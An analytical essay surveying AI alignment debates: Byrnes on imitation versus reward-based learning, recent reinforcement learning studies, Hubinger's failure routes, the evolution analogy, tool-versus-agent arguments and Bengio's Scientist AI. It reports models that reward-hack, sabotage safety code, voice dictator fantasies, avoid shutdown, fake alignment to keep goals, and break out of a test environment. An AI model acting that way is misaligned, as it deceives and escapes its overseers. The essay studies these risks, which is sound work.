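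A commenter asked why there should be only two sources. Byrnes replied that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but not reach superintelligence, and that he would probably have heard of any other promising approach. That is a fair reason to doubt a third source exists, but it doesn't rule out mixtures of the two. Language models are already a mixture, because developers train them first by imitation (pretraining) and then by reinforcement learning.

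"Relies on consequentialism" can therefore mean two things. Developers might use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, or reinforcement learning might change a model so much that pretraining no longer affects how it behaves. Byrnes draws this distinction and says only the second is relevant to his argument, but the first could easily happen without the second.

### Where Byrnes thinks imitation runs out

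Byrnes asks what would happen if someone sealed millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opened it after the equivalent of thousands of years. In a similar situation, humans invented language, science and industry without outside help, using the same brains they had in Pleistocene Africa. Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not do the same.

One difficulty is where to keep the discoveries. The models could write them down and reread them, but a model that had never seen linear algebra in training would struggle to use dozens of interlocking new concepts from its notes. The alternative is to keep training the models on their own ideas, which requires a way to choose which ideas to keep. Mistakes will compound if the models keep whatever seems right, but if they keep what works, they are learning from consequences, and over the centuries this will outweigh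 whatever they learned by imitation.

The commenter who pressed Byrnes hardest said he was describing bad imitation. People invent new fields, the commenter argued, so a good enough imitator of people would too. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, but not the way the person changes during that month. He thinks a model trained on the diaries of a thousand students would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to work out a subject that nobody has invented.

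This is a plausible account of current models but a weaker objection to imitation in general. People rely heavily on consequences to learn, and this doesn't usually make them ruthless. If a model could imitate how people learn, it might pick up their restraint along with their inventiveness, in which case the two sources would no longer lead to opposite characters.

### Whether humanlike goals would survive

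Many researchers hope that a language model can become much more consequentialist while keeping the values it absorbed from human writing. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He says pretraining produces something that understands human values "fairly innately". Understanding a value is different from acting on it, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further and writes that models also inherit humanlike motivations.

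Another commenter on Byrnes's essay thought it more than 50% likely that such systems would stay decent if developers kept up character training, which teaches a model to behave like a character they have described. Byrnes had argued that continual learning would dilute the effects of pretraining to almost nothing. The commenter replied that developers could mix in character training throughout, so that it never became a negligible share of the training.

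Byrnes doubts that this would work for long. In human writing, a person who promises to be honest usually goes on to be honest, and character training relies on the model having learned such patterns. The further the model drifts from human writing, the less reason we have to expect a description of good character to produce good behaviour. Nobody has run the process long enough to see how fast models drift, or whether regular character training would stop them.

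A different objection comes from Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), which denies that training by reward normally produces an agent that wants reward. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever thinking came just before it. If a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the robot's thoughts about rubbish and bins get stronger, and it may come to care about tidy rooms. It would come to care about the button only if thoughts about the button had led to reward.

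If Turner is right, one step in Byrnes's argument is weaker. Byrnes says that consequentialist training turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", because getting caught is what the training punishes. But a model that was honest whenever it earned reward might learn to value honesty. This is more likely for a language model than for an agent that starts from nothing, because a language model's thoughts are already humanlike when that training begins.

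Turner's point doesn't make reward training safe. A robot that cares about tidy rooms still has a reason to avoid being switched off. If a model cheats without being caught, training will strengthen the cheating. Turner and Byrnes could agree on this and still disagree about how often a capable learner would come across cheating that earns reward.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Byrnes cites three papers from 2025 for his claim about today's models. They compare "base" models, which have only been pretrained, with the same models after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

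Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version did.

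For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on A to 60%, but the model stops using the unusual approach that works on B, so its success rate there falls to zero. Its average success rate per attempt rises from 6% to 30%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only A.

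Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got similar gains without further training. Their method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and favours versions with a higher probability under the base model. It aims to raise each answer's probability to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes sixteen times as probable. On a mathematics test, one base model scored 49.6%, which rose to 74.8% with the sampling method and 78.5% with reinforcement learning. On a programming test, which was unlike the problems used in the reinforcement learning, the sampling method scored 57.3% and reinforcement learning 53.7%. The drawback of sampling is that the model generates about nine times as much text.

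*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) describes hybrids in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the trained model would have continued differently, the hybrid steers the base model towards one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an earlier result. With models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the trained model's advantage over the base model on mathematics problems. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mostly taught the trained model when to use skills the base model already had. However, the hybrids needed the trained model's help to choose when to use each kind of step, so the base model couldn't have done this alone.

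The hybrids recovered only 11% when the trained model had learned by copying a stronger model's worked solutions, and about 20% for QwQ-32B, which had copied solutions and then been trained with reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues also found that copying a stronger model let a model solve problems that its base version couldn't. This complicates Byrnes's division because the stronger model had itself learned partly from reward, so a model can acquire the products of consequentialist training by imitation.

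### Results that point the other way

One objection to the measure is that a model given hundreds of attempts may reach a right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that reinforcement learning then helps however many attempts the models get. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by reading their base model's answers to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved. They found sound reasoning for 24 of the problems.

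Another objection is that the test problems were too familiar. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each had seen. Pretraining covered arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised the share that a model solved on its first attempt, but not the share it could solve within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could only occasionally solve, raised the share solved within 128 attempts on longer problems by as much as 42 percentage points.

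Other experiments find that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills in new ways. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems got better at chains of three. The smallest model improved from 40% to 69%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They found that trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, as well as solutions with unfamiliar structures.

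Inventing a new strategy seems to be harder. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or both. Each method suits one of two types of puzzle. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, models that knew both methods had learned which to use and got at least 95% right. Models that knew only one method never invented the other, and levelled off at 50% to 60%. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports scores that mostly stay near zero on mathematics problems that need a new strategy.

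Ordinary reinforcement learning gets stuck on hard problems. A common method samples a group of attempts and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoided this by finding problems at the limit of a model's ability, giving it a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then returning to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of problems that models could solve in 256 attempts was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

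These findings are mostly consistent. Reinforcement learning does little to widen the range of problems a model can solve when the problems are already familiar or far too hard, but it can widen that range for problems in between. Byrnes's argument depends on whether these gains accumulate, because a model that gets slightly further each round could eventually move far beyond human writing. Three rounds with a stronger model's help can't settle that. Most of these models are also small by 2026 standards, and one of Byrnes's commenters pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training. The three papers he cites therefore support his claim better for the models they tested than for the leading ones.

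### Hubinger on models that are fairly well aligned

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he agrees with the optimists that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He still worries about the future, and in early 2024 he listed three ways training might produce a model with bad goals.

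Hubinger estimated the chances of three ways that training a language model could lead to catastrophe. The first was pretraining alone. He originally gave this a 5–10% chance and has since lowered it to 1–5%, because larger models trained to predict text have remained predictors. The second, at 10–15%, was that reinforcement learning would bring out a bad character among the many that a model can imitate from human writing. The third, at 20–25%, was that enough reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world would create an agent with goals of its own.

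Researchers have already seen mild forms of the second problem, and reward hacking can cause it. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

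Training a model to cheat can lead to other misbehavior even without reinforcement learning. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing an answer with the words a grader was looking for. One model, GPT-4.1, then described fantasies of ruling as a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down.

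Both experiments show that a model's decent character can be fragile, which counts against the hope that humanlike goals will simply survive. But they are poor evidence for ruthless consequentialism, because a model gains nothing by telling a researcher that it wants to be a dictator. It seems more likely that the models had learned from human writing that cheats tend to be bad in other ways, and then behaved that way themselves. MacDiarmid's team found that most of the other misbehaviour went away when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. That would be strange if the cheating itself had taught the model to be ruthless, but it makes sense if the model was responding to what the cheating implied about its character.

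Hubinger thinks this problem has been manageable so far because the bad characters often write out their plans in their reasoning, which makes them easy to spot. He expects more capable models to imitate something closer to a real superintelligence than to a fictional villain, and to hide it better.

The third problem worries him most, and he thinks developers have barely encountered it. Companies would pay a lot for an AI that could act as a chief executive. Training a model for such work rewards it for gathering resources and influence, and enough of this training turns it into a coherent agent instead of an imitation of someone. Most such agents would pretend to be aligned in order to keep their goals. Once an agent is pretending successfully, training no longer pushes those goals to change, so they could be almost anything.

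Hubinger's argument is close to Byrnes's. Both say that today's models get their character mainly from pretraining and that training on results could replace it. They differ over how likely that is to end badly. Byrnes thinks it will unless someone makes a technical breakthrough, and calls a 50% chance of human survival far too optimistic. Hubinger's 20–25% also allows for developers noticing the problem and fixing it, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. To find out how far they disagree, we would have to ask Hubinger how likely the third problem is if nobody invents a new way to prevent it.

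Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet superhuman.

### What the proofs of 2026 do to the argument

Byrnes published his essay in February 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, a blog post from that month by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. VP ≠ VNP means, roughly, that no efficient series of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The problem had been open since the late 1970s, so the models had no human proof to copy. Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check.

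Imitation may reach further than Byrnes thought. He wrote that models relying on it would never work things out "way beyond the human-created training data", but he also let his optimist say that they can take one small step past what people have done. He could call the proof a small step, since it belongs to an existing field and uses concepts people had already developed. But if a small step can include a theorem that specialists had failed to prove for more than forty years, then an AI limited to small steps could still transform science, and could be very dangerous if people misused it. Byrnes would then have to rely on the sealed box, which requires whole new fields, each built on the last, and the proofs don't meet that standard.

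The other possibility is that these models already draw heavily on consequentialism. Mathematics suits consequentialism well because a computer can check a proof, so a model can earn reward for results that no person has shown it. If these models already rely on it this much, the claim about today's models was wrong or is out of date, and Byrnes can no longer set aside their behaviour as imitation. If they still behave fairly decently, that is some evidence against the general claim.

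How much evidence a decent model provides against Byrnes depends on what its reward training covered. He is happy for ruthless consequentialists to play chess or design chips, where they have little opportunity to harm anyone, and proving theorems is similar. A model could search ruthlessly for proofs and still have learned how to treat people from human writing. A decent model that had learned from years of results in business or politics would be much stronger evidence against him.

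The proofs alone can't show which possibility is right, since the same proof could come from either source. Asked what might change his mind, Byrnes named three results that would confuse him, though he said that being confused is weaker than changing his mind:

- He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning, and got a model that wasn't ruthless.
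- He would probably be confused if a model had so much reinforcement learning that its reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language, and it still wasn't ruthless.
- He might be confused if trained models produced results that their base models had almost no chance of producing, such as one in 10¹⁰⁰, however cleverly anyone sampled from them.

The experiments on reinforcement learning don't come close to the last of these. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will fail all of 256 attempts about 97% of the time, so a problem that looks impossible in those tests may be one the model solves rarely. The test would also have to add up the probabilities of all correct solutions, because any particular long text is extremely improbable. If a model gives each successive word of a 2,200-word answer a 90% chance, the probability of that exact answer is about one in 10¹⁰⁰,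 even if the model solves the problem every time.

Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to run a fairer version of this test. They could break the proof into its main steps, give their base models the same computing power and proof checker, and see how many steps those models find. If the base models found most of the steps, imitation would explain more of the success than Byrnes thought. If they found almost none, the next question would be how the trained models behave on long tasks where cheating would help and nobody seems to be watching.

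## Whether AI training is the same kind of process as human evolution

Byrnes and Hubinger worry mainly about training AI on results. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the worry to almost any training that resembles today's. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) compares such training to human evolution, so they are classifying a process instead of a system, and they do it by analogy:

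- General claim: a process that selects minds for one outcome produces minds that want other things.
- Classification: training a neural network is such a process.
- Conclusion: a trained AI will want things its developers didn't train it to want.

Evolution favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. Biologists call this success inclusive genetic fitness because it includes the copies that relatives carry. Yet people use contraception, and hardly any men compete to donate sperm. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but stopped doing so once people invented foods like Oreos and Doritos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AIs to fail in a similar way once they have more options. The book argues separately that a superintelligence with strange goals would kill everyone.

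Yudkowsky had compared AI training to human evolution in a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He noted that people's behaviour still served genetic fitness after they took up farming, but stopped doing so with contraception, which was part of a burst of technology too fast for evolution to correct. That same year, Soares coined the term "sharp left turn" for the corresponding moment in AI, when a system's abilities suddenly carry over to many new domains but its good behaviour doesn't.

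The argument uses evolution both as the main evidence for its general claim and as the process that training has to resemble. Engineers had records of thousands of brick buildings, but only one species has invented contraception. That one case is enough to refute the idea that such processes always produce minds that want what they select for, but it can't show that the wants usually differ, or by how much. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that a mind's goals can differ from the standard that selected it, but denies that evolution supports anything much stronger.

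### Whether evolution failed

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* answers the contraception example by pointing to the number of people alive, and argues that human intelligence was an enormous success in evolutionary terms. If clever species tended to lose interest in reproducing, Cannell would expect to find the ruins of some that died out, such as cities built by relatives of the elephant. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, though, because the only species known to have built cities did so very recently.

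In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates two claims that such replies treat as one. The first is that people regularly trade genetic fitness for other things, which he hopes nobody disputes. The second is that the future wouldn't be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value genetic fitness. Cannell's count of people doesn't affect the first claim, and it bears on the second only if the success lasts.

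Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* draws a hopeful lesson from the same history. Evolution selected for particular drives, such as enjoying food and sex, and people still have them. So if the analogy holds, AIs should mostly do what training selected them to do.

Sotala and Soares can agree on every fact about Oreos. If evolution selected for liking sugar, it succeeded, but if it selected for a healthy diet, it succeeded only until people began mass-producing biscuits. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for users' approval might end up valuing approval. The training would have selected for that, but a developer who wanted honest advice would still be disappointed.

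Byrnes, who has reviewed the debate over the sharp left turn, asks whether it would be a success for evolution if medicine someday replaced DNA with another molecule. The question has no answer, because evolution never wanted anything. Developers do want something, so for AI we can drop the word "failed" and ask whether they would be happy with the result. The human case still shows that our drives led to children fairly reliably in the surroundings where they evolved, and do so less reliably in those people have since built.

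### Pope's objection

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight (the strength of one connection) would reduce the error on a batch of examples. It then adjusts all the weights a little and moves on to the next batch.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) objects that evolution adjusted genes, not brains directly. Genes set up the brain's learning rules and innate rewards. Each brain then learned over a lifetime from those rewards and from its own mistaken predictions, with no signal about genetic fitness. Gradient descent shapes what a network learns, so the closer comparison is with learning during a lifetime.

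The worry about AI is that a system will learn in one environment and then misbehave in another. Contraception doesn't show this happening in humans, because the people who use modern contraception also grew up in the modern world. Pope describes ancient and modern people as separate training runs, in which similar brains learned from different surroundings.

Pope also explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most animals, nearly all of that learning is lost at death. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they had learned, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers have no comparable loss to recover, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run. To repeat the human jump in abilities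 for the same reason, they would have to build a learner whose own objective doesn't include human values, let it do billions of times more learning than the process that shapes it, and leave it unsupervised.

Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars exploded because it fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from those explosions. He thinks we should stop citing an event once we understand why it happened and know that the reason doesn't apply to AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Pope's rule seems sound if people apply it to one mechanism at a time. The absence of a billionfold reserve removes one reason to expect a leap in ability, but it isn't evidence about whether training produces the intended goals. Pope also may not have found the whole mechanism.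 A commenter pointed out that human abilities leapt again after the invention of farming, long after culture had begun to accumulate.

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution, and human learning to what a trained model picks up from the text in front of it. The first comparison has some mathematical support. Under certain assumptions, natural selection changes traits, on average, in the direction that raises fitness fastest, much as gradient descent changes a model in the direction that reduces error fastest. If future models learn a great deal during a single long task, with little correction until it ends, they will come closer to meeting Pope's conditions than the models he had in mind.

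### Two lessons from the same comparison

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, use Pope's comparison against the book. They say that a person raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will predictably come to agree, and they conclude that "you do get what you train for."

The example depends on the innate wish to fit in that Byrnes described, which a neural network may lack. Also, when the medieval church condemned interest, merchants wrote contracts that paid it under other names, which looks a lot like specification gaming.

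Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor match for AI training, but he is still pessimistic. In his preferred comparison, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, including the reward function, and a lifetime of learning corresponds to training. He imagines a designer called Ev who built human brains 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted people to have many descendants, so she gave them sensible drives, such as a liking for sweetness and an aversion to pain, tested them in Africa, and left. When she returned, she found them playing video games and taking drugs to change the appetites she had given them. She had never made having descendants an explicit goal in anyone's mind, and this mattered more as people gained power over their surroundings.

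The story answers part of Pope's objection about separate training runs. Modern people do learn in modern surroundings, but earlier generations of learners built those surroundings. An AI that keeps learning and inventing could likewise create unfamiliar situations in which its training no longer gives the intended result.

The better comparison depends partly on the AI. A language model trained to imitate human writing gets detailed instruction about what people say and value, somewhat like a child absorbing a culture. An agent that learns from a reward function more closely resembles Ev's humans. "AI training" covers both, so someone who accepts the classification for one hasn't yet accepted it for the other.

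Pope and others also argue that alignment should extend further than ability, because it is easier to know what people want than to bring it about. For example, most people know they oppose a super-plague even though they couldn't make one. An AI that had learned people's preferences could apply them to inventions nobody has made yet. Byrnes replies that this works only if the preferences keep guiding the AI as it repeatedly rethinks its ideas. He doesn't think observations of current models can settle that, because those models don't yet learn in this open-ended way. One commenter expected gradual progress to give some warning. Byrnes agrees that the transition may well be gradual, but he thinks people will waste the time.

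### What Yudkowsky and Soares answer

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ, and think the difference makes AIs less likely to be kind. They give their reasons in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. Our ancestors needed to look honest before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe. A complete guide to lying couldn't fit in the genes, so evolution sometimes produced people who really cared about honesty, which was a simpler solution. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights at once and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so that solution is less necessary. A model can learn to predict what a friend would say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict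 what a drunk would say without getting drunk.

Both sides therefore rely on the fact that gradient descent can adjust every weight. Barnett and colleagues infer that a network's behaviour will follow its training closely, while Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a network has many ways to behave well in training without good motives. Both inferences could be right, because adjusting every weight can make a network fit its training examples very well without determining what it will do in other situations.

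In the reward-hacking experiments, models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in other situations, so training seems to change something like a general character instead of only storing separate patterns. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train a good character, although the behavior that spread in these experiments was bad.

The two sides also interpret chatbots' behaviour differently. The book's supplement lists blackmail, cheating and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" as signs of alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues think these look like ordinary human vices. Yudkowsky and Soares discount chatbots' friendliness because developers trained them to sound friendly. That is reasonable, but the same caution applies to much of the nastiness, since chatbots can imitate the nastiness in human writing.

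### Testing the analogy feature by feature

An analogy supports a classification only if the new case shares the feature that caused the failure in the old one, so the first step is to identify that feature rather than count resemblances. *The Selfish Machine* describes the work of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who judges how close a process comes to a typical case of natural selection by placing it along several dimensions, such as how faithfully things copy themselves. AI training could be far from typical on most of these dimensions and still share the feature that made human wants diverge from fitness.

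A third case can help to find the feature. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding. Like human evolution, it works through genes and gives feedback only once a generation. Yet dogs have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. So slow feedback and control limited to genes are not enough to produce the failure. Unlike evolution, dog breeders choose what to select for and can stop breeding from animals that have a trait they dislike. AI developers can do both of these things faster than breeders can.

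The comparison has an obvious gap because no dog has ever been able to stop the breeding. The essay suggests that superintelligent dogs might replace people with more devoted owners. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has nevertheless argued that if careful, friendly people kept breeding animals for friendliness, the method would plausibly keep working until the animals were far more capable than humans are now. If he is right, the general claim is false for processes with a careful supervisor.

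Another candidate for the feature is that no genome or ancient human mind contained the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't attach anyone's motives to it. Language models can already define both genetic fitness and human welfare. This removes one obstacle, but a model can have a concept without caring about it, as the essay on breeding acknowledges.

| Feature | Human evolution | Training a neural network | Who treats it as decisive |
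|---|---|---|---|
| What the process selects | Genes, which set up a brain's learning and drives | Every weight in the network | Barnett and colleagues, as a reason to expect predictable motives; Yudkowsky and Soares, as a reason to expect imitation without kindness |
| How often feedback comes | Once a generation, after about a billion brain updates | After every batch of examples | Pope, as a reason not to expect a leap like the human one |
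| Whether a designer can inspect and correct | There was no designer | Developers can test, partly inspect and retrain, while the AI lets them | Barnett and colleagues, as a reason for hope; Yudkowsky and Soares, because the chance ends |

Accepting the classification doesn't require pessimism, either. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if AI's evolution turns out to be relevantly similar to ours, AIs may become moral without anyone forcing them to, because evolution gave people a moral sense that helped them cooperate. It adds that any sufficiently intelligent social being is likely to adopt certain norms for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that evolution wouldn't produce human values again even if it started over from jellyfish, and that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs. The two cases may also differ in a relevant feature, since cooperation benefited our ancestors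 because they needed one another, and a superintelligence might not need anyone.

The remaining difference is correction, which the example of dogs suggests is the most important. Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that developers can correct today's models, but they argue that developers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to resist, and need those methods to work once it is strong enough to win. They add that an AI able to modify itself might remove any kindness it had gained from training, as *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* explains. Barnett and colleagues doubt there is a sharp line between weak and strong. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can still find and fix problems.

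The philosopher William MacAskill made a related objection in a review, saying that developers can test models in a wide variety of situations. *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, answers that present work is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient, particularly if future AIs help with the research. The comparison with evolution can't settle that question, because nobody was there to try correcting evolution.

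## Whether a system that only predicts is an agent

The arguments about reward, evolution and expected utility all concern systems that pursue something. One way to escape them is to build an AI that pursues nothing and only answers questions. Someone who proposes this can accept the general claim and reject the classification:

- General claim: highly capable agents tend to seek power and resist correction.
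- Classification: advanced AI systems will be agents.
- Conclusion: advanced AI systems will tend to seek power and resist correction.

### Google Maps as the model

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the organisation where Yudkowsky worked. One of his objections, reposted by a reader as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps plans routes far better than a person can, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best ones, and the driver decides what to do. Karnofsky granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, but said the program wasn't trying to maximise one. Six years later, Shah made much the same point about a twitching robot.

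Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, reviewed a draft and thought the objection about tools was wrong, but admitted that the institute had never answered it clearly in writing. Yudkowsky then did so in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he renamed the proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and the important word in the name is "planning". Google Maps also plans, but drivers care about a few things, such as time and tolls, and can usually see whether a route makes sense. A plan to cure a disease might affect thousands of things people care about, and nobody could check them all by reading the plan.

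In the LessWrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, readers tried banning both words. They wanted to know how a tool ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent programmed with the same goal. One example was an AI that has to get rid of a patient's disease by writing a report. If it scores reports by whether the disease is gone afterwards, the highest-scoring report may be one that frightens the patient to death. A commenter replied that this AI is still an agent, because a tool would work out the best treatment and display it without choosing the display for its effect on the reader.

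That distinction seems right, and it means that a system can be an agent even if it can only print text. The commenter also admitted that the more exactly one defines a tool, the less confident one can be that nearly all powerful AIs will be tools, which is the usual trade-off between narrow and broad kinds.

### What people will build

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern objects instead that people will prefer agents to tools, because agents that act on their own and learn how to learn will be more intelligent, more efficient and worth more money. This is a claim about what people will build, and it could be true even if every tool were perfectly safe.

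The forecast has held up well, since companies now deploy agents widely. Gwern's reason for it, that every problem is fundamentally a reinforcement learning problem, has held up less clearly. If Byrnes is right that language models got most of their ability from imitating text, people built these agents by first training a predictor and then making it an agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares think companies would get agents even without trying. In *Aren't AIs just tools?* they argue that training an AI to be more effective also makes it more driven. They cite OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Unlike Gwern, they argue that the tool itself would turn out to be an agent.

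The formula for the chance of failure shows why it matters which objection someone makes. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. As before, *c* is the chance that the system is an agent, and *b* is the chance of a disaster if it isn't.

| Case | *c* | *b* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advanced AI | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| A tool that stays a tool | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
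| A tool whose plans are dangerous | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| A tool that people have an 80% chance of turning into an agent | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

A designer can fix the third case only by making the plans safer. In the fourth case, the tool may need no changes, but people need a reason to leave it alone.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio's "Scientist AI" is a far more detailed attempt at a tool. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes it as a system that explains events and estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. It could help human scientists, check the actions that agents propose, and help people build more capable AI safely. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio compares it to the laws of physics, which yield predictions but have no preference about what happens. He models it on a theoretical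 scientist, who tries to understand the data and leaves the experiments to others.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the proposal into a list of requirements and a theorem. They haven't built the system. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

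The training data must distinguish facts from claims. Measurements, program outputs and proved theorems go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that a particular source said something on a particular date. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would go in as a record that the Flat Earth Society said so in 2025. To explain such a record, the system has to consider whether the claim is true.

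Suppose a company sells a pill that, based on other evidence, has a 20% chance of working. The company has a 95% chance of saying the pill works if it does, and a 90% chance of saying so if it doesn't. A good predictor of text should therefore be 91% confident that the company will say the pill works. But the company's claim raises the probability that the pill works only from 20% to 21%. Training a model to imitate text teaches it to estimate how likely a statement is to be made, while Bengio wants to be able to ask how likely the statement is to be true.

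The 21% is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from some starting probabilities and all the data. During training, the Predictor is scored on how far its answers are from these posteriors, and the score is zero only if every answer matches. Nobody can calculate all the posteriors exactly, so training can only approach them. Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest", even if it is wrong, when it depends only on the evidence and the starting probabilities and not on what the answer will cause.

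Training must also be "consequence-invariant". Developers may train the Predictor to forecast what would happen if they released an answer, but they may not reward it for what the answer causes. They also can't choose between two versions by measuring which made fewer errors after release. They may use what happened after release only as data for a later version.

The formal definition requires training to treat two futures alike if they share the same past and the starting probabilities don't distinguish between them. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. If a predictor that meets the condition gives a 70% chance of a step to the right when the marker is at 3, it must give a 70% chance of a step to the left when the marker is at −3. It can't steer the marker to 5 from everywhere, because it would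 have to push right at both 3 and −3. But it could keep steering the marker back to 0, since it would push left at 3 and equally hard to the right at −3. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and say that the requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

Some forecasts make themselves true, so more than one forecast can be accurate. If a trusted system announces a 5% chance that a bank will fail, customers may leave their money where it is, and 5% will be about right. If it announces 90%, they may rush to withdraw it, and 90% will be about right. Choosing which forecast to give is therefore an act of steering. In Scientist AI, the scaffold, which is the program code around the Predictor, makes this choice. It has to follow written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm, and people can at least see who wrote them.

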